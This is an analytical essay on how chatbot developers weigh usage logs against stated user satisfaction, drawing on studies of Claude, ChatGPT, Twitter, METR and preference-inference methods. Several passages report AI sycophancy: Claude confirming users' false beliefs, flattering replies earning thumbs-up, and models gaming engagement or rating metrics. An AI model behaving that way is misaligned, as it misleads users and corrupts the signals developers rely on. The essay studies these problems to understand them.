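In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, hand the user's moral judgments over to the AI, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. An example of the last is a long exchange in which the AI writes every message to a romantic interest and the user sends them word for word.

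Severe cases were rare. The most common type, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In these conversations, the AI seldom made things up and more often confirmed what the user already believed, for example that neighbors or government agents were following them.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This held for all three types of harm and across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships than when they ask about code.

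In a few dozen conversations, users came back after acting on what the AI had written. Some had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared might have been sincere and still not have reflected the user's later regret.

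A delayed question would catch regrets of this sort, but not every problem. Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs that the AI confirmed, and many had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. A survey a month later might have recorded them as satisfied, because a delay improves a stated judgment only if the person learns something in the meantime.

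The study can't establish that users gave high ratings because of the disempowering parts. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and users had no other reply to compare. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the classifiers make mistakes. The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted a message without returning to say so. "Potential" is also a broad term, since many people who ask for a ready-made message will never regret sending it.

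Replacing users with a more careful judge may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented requests, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers have studied return visits less directly than ratings. The closest evidence comes from a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

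People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, spent less time with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores on these measures but didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so some people may have chatted more because their month was going badly. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Kirk and colleagues' larger trial of warm and cold chatbots found no clear benefit from a month of use, which is consistent with the view that returning to a chatbot doesn't prove it helps.

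Participants had agreed to open ChatGPT every day, so their daily visits aren't evidence of what they wanted. They chose only how much extra time to spend, and on average they spent little. Typical use was 5.3 minutes a day, although one person averaged almost 28.

The results for voice suggest that more use is not necessarily a sign of harm. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text. At the same level of use, however, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded as daily use rose. A designer who rejected the engaging voice only because it increased use might have removed something that was good for most people.

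### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025 and was less validating. Many people hated the change. In the introduction to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview with Turley for The Verge, Heath recalls that people missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that others told the company the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend.

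The complaints about GPT-4o's replacement are the best evidence against dismissing approval as a reflex. These people had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with GPT-5, so their preference was more considered than a thumbs-up, and they went to some trouble to express it. But people can miss something that didn't benefit them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew more attached to warm chatbots while enjoying them less. We also can't tell from the complaints how many people preferred GPT-5 and kept quiet, and vocal users had also rejected the flattery of the April update.

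Users can miss a model's warmth without necessarily wanting it to agree with them. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the AI took their side did. A chatbot could therefore sound friendly and still tell someone to apologize, at least in arguments like those tested. OpenAI has since let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly," so they can ask for warmth directly instead of rewarding it one reply at a time.

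Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting human desire to have decisions made for us, and they don't count such deference as harmful in itself. Even if that desire exists, it doesn't settle whether a company should go along with it. By their definition, a person who asks for a ready-made breakup message, sends it, and is still glad a month later has lost nothing, as long as the message was true to what she valued. But a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish her from someone who regretted the message the next morning.

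## Methods for combining use data with stated judgments

Developers can combine behavioral traces with stated satisfaction in several ways, but none of them lets the data settle a conflict by itself. Somebody always has to supply something the data doesn't contain, such as a weight, a signal to trust, or an assumption about why people act as they do. A made-up example makes these additions easy to see. A company tests two response styles for its chatbot, X and Y, on similar groups of users. (The letters are only labels here and have nothing to do with the X and Y in earlier formulas.)

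| | Users who keep chatting | Users who say they are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Style X | 60% | 45% |
| Style Y | 40% | 65% |

### Weights and floors

The simplest method is the weighted sum that most platforms use to rank posts. The company picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

score = w × share who keep chatting + (1 − w) × share who are satisfied

With w = 0.4, style Y wins, 0.55 to 0.51. With w = 0.6, style X wins, 0.54 to 0.50. The two styles tie when w = 0.5. More data would make the four percentages more precise, but the company would still have to choose w.

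The effect of a weight depends on the units, so 0.5 is not necessarily neutral. Suppose the company records the number of messages per chat instead of the share of users who continue, and the averages are 6 for X and 4 for Y. X and Y then tie at a weight of about 0.09, and a weight of 0.5 puts X far ahead. Weights also go out of date. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that watching a video presumably meant less once Twitter began playing videos automatically.

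A weighted average causes trouble under heavy optimization because a gain in one signal can make up for any loss in the other. At w = 0.5, a style that kept 95 percent of users chatting and satisfied 15 percent would score 0.55 and beat both X and Y. Training will tend to raise whichever signal is easier to raise. The company has treated the exchange rate between the signals as known and constant, though it hasn't declared either one to be the truth.

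A floor prevents that kind of trade by having the company maximize one signal while considering only styles that reach a minimum on the other. If the company maximizes continued chatting but requires at least half of users to be satisfied, X is excluded and Y wins. If it maximizes satisfaction but requires at least half of users to keep chatting, Y is excluded and X wins. The second rule sounds more respectful of users' opinions, but it picks the style that fewer users like.

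A floor can also act as a weight. Suppose the company requires 50 percent satisfaction overall but can give different users different styles. It gets the most chatting by giving X to three quarters of them and Y to the rest, which satisfies exactly 50 percent and keeps 55 percent chatting. Raising the floor by one percentage point would lower chatting by one point, the same trade-off as a weight of 0.5.

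Satisfaction above the floor adds nothing to the reward, so heavy optimization will push satisfaction down to the floor. A style may also pass the survey by luck when its true satisfaction rate is below the floor. If the company surveys 275 users of each style, a style that really satisfies 45 percent has about a 5 percent chance of reaching 50 percent. Among 20 such styles, the chance that at least one passes is about 62 percent. An average can also hide poor results for a small group, like the vulnerable 2 percent of users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, so some floors need to apply to each group separately.

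### Joint estimation of real and stated choices

Transport planners have for decades combined what travelers do with what they say. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa described one method in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They found that commuters' stated intentions could help predict how they traveled, provided the model corrected for bias and random error.

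Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a rail operator considering upgrading more of its trains. Four of the 26 daily trains already had high-grade cars at no extra fare, but these were always full, so ticket sales couldn't show how many more people wanted them. The researchers recorded how passengers were traveling and had them rank rail, bus and car under imagined conditions, such as 13 high-grade trains a day.

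The model gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is. For real trips the utility is v = bx + a, and for survey answers it is u = bx + g. Here x stands for features such as time and cost, and b for how much each one matters. The terms a and g cover whatever affects only real trips or only survey answers, including survey bias. The chances of choosing option i are then

real trip: e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ)

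survey answer: e^(µuᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(µuⱼ)

The scale factor µ allows for different amounts of noise. If it is below 1, survey answers are more random than real choices. The researchers look for the values of b, a, g and µ that maximize the joint log-likelihood:

log L = Σ log(chance of each real choice) + Σ log(chance of each survey choice)

The estimate of µ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the two kinds of data were about equally noisy. The model predicted that 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5 to 77.4 percent.

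The most questionable assumption is that b is the same in both kinds of data. Business travelers valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen in their real choices and 400 yen in the survey, and the joint estimate was 560. These figures are imprecise, but the published results allow a test. The log-likelihoods of the two separate models add up to −420.4, while the joint model, with three fewer parameters, has a log-likelihood of −427.6. Twice the difference is 14.3, well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5 percent level, so the shared b fits noticeably worse. The test exaggerates the evidence somewhat because it treats all the survey answers as independent, although one passenger could give up to four. Hensher, Rose and Greene raise the same problem with a popular shortcut for joint estimation in *Combining RP and SP data*.

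Styles X and Y would cause a more basic problem for the model. On its log-odds scale, X leads by 0.81 on continued chatting and trails by 0.82 on satisfaction. A scale factor can change the size of a difference but not its direction. If the company requires a single ranking of the two styles, the best fit treats one dataset as noise, nearly always the smaller one. With a million logged chats and a thousand survey answers, X ranks higher. If the company lets g differ between the styles, the model attributes Y's lead in the survey to bias, and X still ranks higher.

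Morikawa and colleagues make predictions using only the half of the model that describes real choices, because they want to know what people will do. This suits a railway that needs to know how many seats it will fill. A chatbot company that used the method unchanged would treat use as the truth and stated satisfaction as biased evidence about use. Training heavily on the result would then prolong chats much as training on usage logs alone would.

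### One hidden reward behind every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this kind of model to almost anything a person does around a robot. They interpret each action as a choice that is roughly rational given a hidden reward r, which represents what the person wants. The designer has to specify the options the person had, and what each option means for the robot's behavior. Switching a robot off, for example, means that it stands still from then on, and the alternative was to let it carry on. If C is the set of options, then

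chance of choosing c = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the choice is random. When the person chooses between two replies and β is 1, this is the usual formula for a reward model.

The same formula covers physical traces. If people can reach a room by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, a robot can infer that they have been avoiding the carpet. This reverses the inference from worn museum tiles. The formula also suggests a less obvious reading of ratings. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected, so a thumbs-down may mean that a reply was disappointing rather than bad.

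To combine several pieces of feedback, the designer multiplies their chances together and works backward to the rewards that would make them all likely. Suppose each chatbot style is worth either +1 or −1 to its users, and leaving is worth 0. Suppose also that the survey answer follows the same formula with its own β. The average evidence from each user that a style is good, in log-odds, is then

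style X: 0.2 × β(chat) − 0.1 × β(survey)

style Y: −0.2 × β(chat) + 0.3 × β(survey)

The 0.2 for style X is the 60 percent who kept chatting minus the 40 percent who didn't, and the other numbers are calculated the same way. X scores higher than Y if β(chat) is larger than β(survey), and lower if it is smaller. The β values therefore weight the two signals, as the arbitrary w did, and the styles again tie when the weights are equal. Unlike w, β measures how reliably people express what they want through a given signal, so a developer could estimate it from tasks where everyone agrees which answer is better.

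Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. If flattery leads people both to keep chatting and to say they are satisfied, the calculation counts one cause twice and assigns a higher probability to a wrong conclusion.

The approach has two advantages over a fixed score. It yields a range of plausible rewards, so a cautious system can ask for more feedback when those rewards conflict. It can also treat how a person chooses to give feedback as evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks a correction wouldn't be enough. However, the approach depends on its model of the person. Under heavy optimization, a system will favor behavior whose value the model overestimates. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model could produce a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

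### When the model assumes the wrong options

Getting the options wrong can do more damage than getting β wrong. Suppose an employee's company pays only for a chatbot with style X. If the model wrongly includes style Y as an option, each day of use counts as further evidence that she prefers X. If the model correctly includes only X, the numerator and denominator of the formula are identical, so the probability that she uses X is 1 whatever X is worth to her. Even a year of logs should then leave the estimate of her preference unchanged.

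Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person could have chosen. In simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred what she wanted while assuming a different set of routes. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set. Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, which means many errors were harmless, but the averages differed greatly. When the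 person lacked the best route overall but the robot's set included all of hers, average regret was 0.23. When she lacked the best route and also had routes the robot didn't know about, average regret was 2.06, and the worst case was almost 25.

In the worst cases, the person had chosen the less bad of two terrible routes. Every alternative the robot assumed she had was better, so it concluded that she preferred a long route through lava.

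Suppose a customer can either use a customer-service chatbot or wait 40 minutes on the phone, and she uses the chatbot. If the preference model treats talking to a person immediately as one of her options, it will infer that she prefers the chatbot to a person, when the opposite may be true. A company training on that inference would have a reason to hire fewer people, which would lengthen the phone queue and produce more of the same evidence.

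Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes the worst type of mistake less likely. Their evidence comes from small grids and mostly random sets of options, so the size of the effect with real users is unknown. Assuming more options also wouldn't help the employee with one chatbot, because the model already includes an option she doesn't have.

### Trusting one anchor signal

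Milli, Belli and Hardt propose that the designer pick an "anchor", a signal whose meaning is clear, and use it to interpret all the others. At Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet.

A simplified version shows how an anchor works. Suppose chatbot users press thumbs-down only after a worthless reply, and 4 percent of those who get a worthless reply press it. Then

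share of worthless replies = share of users who press / 0.04

Suppose a company assumes that 4 percent of users who get a worthless reply press the complaint button. If 2.2 percent of style X's users press it and 1.4 percent of style Y's do, the company infers that 55 percent of X's replies and 35 percent of Y's are worthless, and chooses Y. But if X is so friendly that only 2 percent of its disappointed users complain, the company would record a rate of 1.1 percent for X, conclude that only 27.5 percent of its replies are worthless, and choose X by mistake.

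The full method produces the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it. It requires a diagram of which behaviors influence which others, and an anchor that meets three conditions. The anchor must depend on whether the user valued the item, regardless of what else the user did. No other recorded behavior can depend on the anchor. And when someone uses the anchor, the evidence it provides about value can't depend on the behaviors that led up to it.

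Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. To get started, they assumed that half of the notifications picked by the algorithm were valuable and that none of those sent at random were. The diagram turned out to matter a great deal. People were more likely to press "See less often" after looking at a tweet, so clicks at first appeared to be a sign of low value. Adding a link from clicking and opening to the button reversed this:

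| What the user did | Estimated chance of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The final model also captured combinations of signals that a weighted sum would miss. Long activity in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91 percent), but much weaker evidence if the user was already in the app when they clicked (64 percent).

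These results look reasonable, but Milli and colleagues judged the diagrams partly by whether the results looked reasonable. They recommend checking the estimates against surveys of what users value, but don't report doing so.

Optimization can make both the anchor and the learned relationships less reliable. A chatbot that discourages complaints can raise its estimated value while disappointing just as many people. A feed that learned to provoke replies would also get angrier ones, making a reply weaker evidence of value. Refitting the model on new data would correct the second problem only as long as the anchor kept its meaning. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. Choosing a different anchor changes the definition of value, and a designer can't use the statistics to determine which definition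 is right.

### Predicting survey answers for everyone

A company that trusts its survey can use a small sample of answers to train a model that predicts satisfaction from usage logs, much as Meta did with short videos. The model can then estimate a satisfaction score for every chat or post, including the many that nobody rated.

The score can contain only as much about satisfaction as the logs do. Suppose the survey finds these shares of satisfied users:

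| | Kept chatting | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Style X | 40% | 52.5% |
| Style Y | 50% | 75% |

These figures match the original example, with 45 percent of X's users satisfied and 65 percent of Y's. If the prediction model's only input is whether each user kept chatting, it learns to predict 44 percent satisfaction for people who continued and 66 percent for people who stopped. Applied to all the logs, it gives X an average of 52.8 percent and Y 57.2 percent. Y still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to about 4, and a modest lead for X could easily have disappeared.

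The company can correct the averages by continuing to survey a random sample of each style's users and adding the average prediction error to that style's estimate. For style X, the error is 45 − 52.8 = −7.8 points, which brings the estimate back to 45. Uneven response rates need a further correction, similar to the one for missing copies in chat logs. Neither correction makes the scores of individual replies more accurate, and a chatbot trains on those scores.

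This method treats survey answers as true, including any effects of flattery, politeness or faulty memory. Heavy optimization adds the prediction model's errors. In the example, stopping predicts satisfaction, so a chatbot could reach the highest possible score of 66 percent by getting every user to leave. A similar mistake led Meta's assistant to say goodbye repeatedly. New surveys would expose the problem, but only if the company kept running them after training began.

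### Surrogate indices for delayed outcomes

A company may care most about something it can't observe for months, such as whether people still think the chatbot helped them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate such effects from short-term signals. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who got which version and what happened soon afterward. The other records the same early signals and the long-term outcome for other people, without needing to know which version they got. The calculation is

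index = average long-term outcome among people with the same early signals and background

estimated effect = average index in one group − average index in the other

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum whose weights come from a regression. Suppose the company asks past users after six months whether the chatbot helped them. Each extra point of continued chatting goes with 0.1 more points of "yes" answers, and each extra point of satisfaction with 0.5 more. Style X's predicted lead is

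0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = −8 points

so Y wins. But if the long-term outcome is whether people still subscribe, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.1:

0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × (−20) = +6 points

and X wins. The data now fixes the weights, but only after somebody has chosen the outcome, which the method treats as the truth.

The estimate is valid under three assumptions. Assignment to versions must be as good as random. The relationship between early signals and the outcome must be the same in both sets of data. The third assumption, which is the hardest to meet, is that the version affects the outcome only through the early signals. It fails if, for example, an agreeable chatbot gradually makes people worse at handling arguments without changing how long they chat or how they rate it. Nobody can test this assumption with only the two sets of data.

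Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and tried to estimate them with data from three other places. Using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, they came close to the program's measured effect over nine years. Their estimate of its effect on employment was also more precise, with a standard error 35 percent smaller. The result is encouraging, but a thumbs-up is a less natural proxy for a better life than early employment is for later employment.

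Ordinary logs may also omit a factor that affects both the early signals and the outcome. For example, people with more free time chat more and keep their subscriptions. If free time explains most of the 0.4 in the second calculation, and extra chatting itself adds only 0.05, X's predicted lead of 6 points becomes a deficit of 1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can produce a surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method meant to handle such hidden factors.

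Practitioners seem less worried about reversals than the theory might suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. The simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-term measure itself, was often hard to beat.

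The exceptions include changes to content quality, the kind a chatbot developer would worry about. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rephrasing their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

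The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn them from. The outcomes platforms track are also mostly use and revenue. The Netflix result is therefore good evidence that early use predicts later use, but it is not good evidence that either benefits people.

A surrogate index can still be a better target than the early signals. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers should get an intervention. One rule used an index that predicted revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the intervention's effect were indistinguishable from the true 18-month results. Another rule directly maximized revenue in the first one to six months and did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The intervention in that test was fixed, whereas a chatbot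 can develop new behavior during training. It might learn flattery that raises satisfaction today without improving the answer users give six months later, and the old index would still reward it.

### Separating utility from impulse by return times

All of these methods except reward-rational choice need a survey, a trusted button or a delayed outcome to make sense of use. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to find the value in behavior alone by looking at when people come back. They assume that a tempting visit makes another one likely for a short time, while a useful visit has a weaker but longer-lasting effect. The rate of new visits at any moment is

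rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [i × m e^(−md) + u × n e^(−nd)]

where d is the time since a past visit, and m and n are the speeds at which the two effects fade, with m larger than n. The number i is how many extra visits the impulse from that visit triggers on average, and u is how many its usefulness triggers. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes, which trigger aftershocks.

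Suppose time is in days, m is 4 and n is 1. Style X has i = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and style Y has i = 0.1 and u = 0.3. The extra visits that one visit directly triggers are then

| | First 6 hours | After the first day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style X | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Style Y | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

A company that counts visits would choose X. One that estimated u would choose Y, without asking anyone a question.

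Agarwal and colleagues link i and u to the content of each visit, so they can estimate how tempting and how useful different items are to a given person. They prove that enough data can separate the two if the effects fade at different speeds, the content varies enough, and the items shown don't depend on when the person previously visited. Most personalized feeds would violate the last condition, because they adapt to each visit.

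Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. It recovered the users' tastes well when the impulse faded four times as fast as the usefulness, and very poorly when the two faded at the same speed. That test used about a million visits by one simulated user. A real person who opened a chatbot ten times a day would need 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if their tastes are in fact similar.

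The method treats a user's return after a delay as a sign of value. But a student may come back to TikTok next week because her friends are there, and an employee may come back to a chatbot because it is the only one at work. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment to warm chatbots, which the model could well count as usefulness.

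Agarwal and colleagues recommend ranking items by estimated usefulness and warn against simply maximizing the number of daily users, which a platform could do with tempting content. But even the usefulness estimate would be a risky target for a chatbot under heavy training, because the chatbot could raise it by ending each conversation with a promise to ask about the user's week on Friday. Asking users who came back on Friday whether they were glad they did would help detect this.

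## Deciding which signal to follow when they disagree

Every method for combining behavioral data with stated judgments requires deciding how much to trust each, and that decision should depend on what the developer needs to know. Past choices predict future choices fairly well, which helps a system that only has to act as a person would, but they are weaker evidence of whether an experience was good for that person. On some questions, such as whether a tool saves time, both behavior and stated opinions can be misleading.

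### Describing preferences or demonstrating them

Someone who wants an AI agent to make decisions for her can either write it instructions or let it see decisions she has already made. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 adults in the United States.

Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, while able to see their earlier choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonus depended on a single lottery, which either they or the AI had picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and measured how often each correctly predicted the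 new choices.

| What the AI received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from harder questions or from questions designed to detect inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two choices from easy questions weren't enough, probably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

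The instructions worked less well than the choices mainly because of how people wrote them. Claude's versions worked about as well as the choices and were more than six times as long as the participants' own. Choices had no significant advantage for people with consistent attitudes to risk. They helped more with people who, for example, took a sure payment over a gamble but switched to the gamble when the chances of winning either were cut by the same proportion. A handful of choices can reveal such a pattern, which few people could describe in a short note.

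Participants often couldn't tell which approach worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46 percent and instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one for the AI to use. Among those for whom one worked better, 56 percent picked it, which isn't significantly more than chance. A company therefore can't count on users to know whether an AI should follow their instructions or their choices.

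This is good evidence for using behavior to predict behavior, but it doesn't show that behavior is the better guide to what people want. The advantage of three percentage points is about 0.4 of a question out of 13. More importantly, the study measured success against the participants' own later choices. Suppose someone writes that she wants the highest average payment, then takes the safe option every time because gambling makes her nervous. An AI that copied her choices would score better than one that followed her instructions, regardless of which she preferred. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes what people say differ from what they do.

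An AI that receives both kinds of information has to resolve conflicts between them, even if its developer never decided how. When the choices and the instructions led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training explain the gap, but they didn't test this.

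### When behavior and opinion are both wrong

Programming is a useful case because researchers can time the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

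Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 39 percent. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. But they did each task only once, with AI either allowed or not, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

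Their behavior was no better a guide to speed. They were free to ignore the AI whenever it slowed them down, but they used it in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where the researchers allowed it, and 69 percent kept using the code editor Cursor after the trial. An evaluator with only usage logs and a survey would have found that the two agreed and concluded that the tool saved time.

The timings showed how fast the programmers worked, but not whether they were right to keep using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many kept using it only because they had misjudged their speed. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which could make up for working more slowly.

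AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown can't be used to judge current tools. Their effect has also become harder to measure. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and 4 percent less for the newcomers. The confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

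METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which removed people who might have gained most from it, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One explained that "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" the old way. Turning down paid work to keep a tool is a strong sign that someone values it, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It doesn't prove that the tool saves time, since the programmers in the first trial had also been confident that it did.

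Asking more careful questions helps, up to a point. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and asked separately about speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI to build things that nobody much needed, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly toward the view that knowing about the earlier trial made the staff's answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could find public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

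It also matters which behavior a company counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, comparing people who began using AI coding tools with similar people one year earlier. Three generations of tools together increased commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, by 180 percent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, or finished versions, by only 30 percent.

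They also found that new apps became more common in four app marketplaces, but total use of them in their first three months didn't rise. All of these measures are behavioral traces. A company that counted commits would conclude that AI had nearly tripled its programmers' output, while one that counted releases would see an increase of less than a third.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They didn't assign the tools at random, so programmers who adopted AI may have been about to get busier anyway. However, they matched people on earlier activity and found no sign that trends diverged before adoption. They also didn't measure quality directly, and couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

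When a chatbot's answer has a result that the user cares about, developers should check that result before weighing clicks against ratings. They can test whether the code runs, whether the refund arrived, or whether a student can solve the next problem without help. But someone who talks to a chatbot about her marriage isn't trying to finish faster, so how long she spends won't show whether the conversation was worthwhile.

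### Whose judgment should count

When developers have no result to measure, they need another standard for deciding when a signal is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several. One is to follow revealed preferences, which means the AI does what a person's behavior suggests she wants. This has practical advantages, because the AI can observe behavior directly and respond without waiting for instructions.

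Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior, and people rarely face some of the choices that matter most, such as those in an emergency. Gabriel also sees no obvious reason why the preferences people reveal through their choices should have authority. Ignorance or addiction can lead people to choose things that harm them, and some people want to control or hurt others. People who have had little may also come to want less, so an AI that gives them only what they choose would preserve their disadvantage.

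Informed preferences are what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. A reflective judgment is the closest thing to them that a company can collect. This standard corrects for ignorance and bad reasoning, but someone has to decide what counts as a correction, so the company is no longer only observing what people want. The standard also doesn't rule out harm, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else.

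Instead of following preferences, an AI could serve people's interests, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. But a theft can be in the thief's interest, so an AI also needs moral principles to settle what it may do to other people. These could combine a user's directions with limits on harm. Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than decide for themselves which morality is true.

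For decisions that mainly affect the user, her reflective judgment deserves more weight than her behavior because it can take that behavior into account. After seeing a record of her own use, she can decide that she was wasting her time, or that she was wrong to feel guilty about it. But her judgment is only as good as her information. METR's programmers had plenty of time to reflect and were still mistaken about their speed.

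The two signals may also reflect different preferences that a person really has. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as having layers, from immediate wants, through practical goals and commitments about who one is, to general values. Someone who chats with an AI at midnight may want comfort, want to sleep, and want to be a person who calls her friends when she is upset. Her chat log mostly shows the want for comfort, and a survey the next morning might show either of the others.

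Kanwal and Tran also argue that people form and change their preferences partly through the technology they use, so an AI shouldn't treat those preferences as a fixed target. They want developers to control how AI influences people's preferences over time, so that any changes rest on sound beliefs, don't result from manipulation, and are ones people endorse on reflection.

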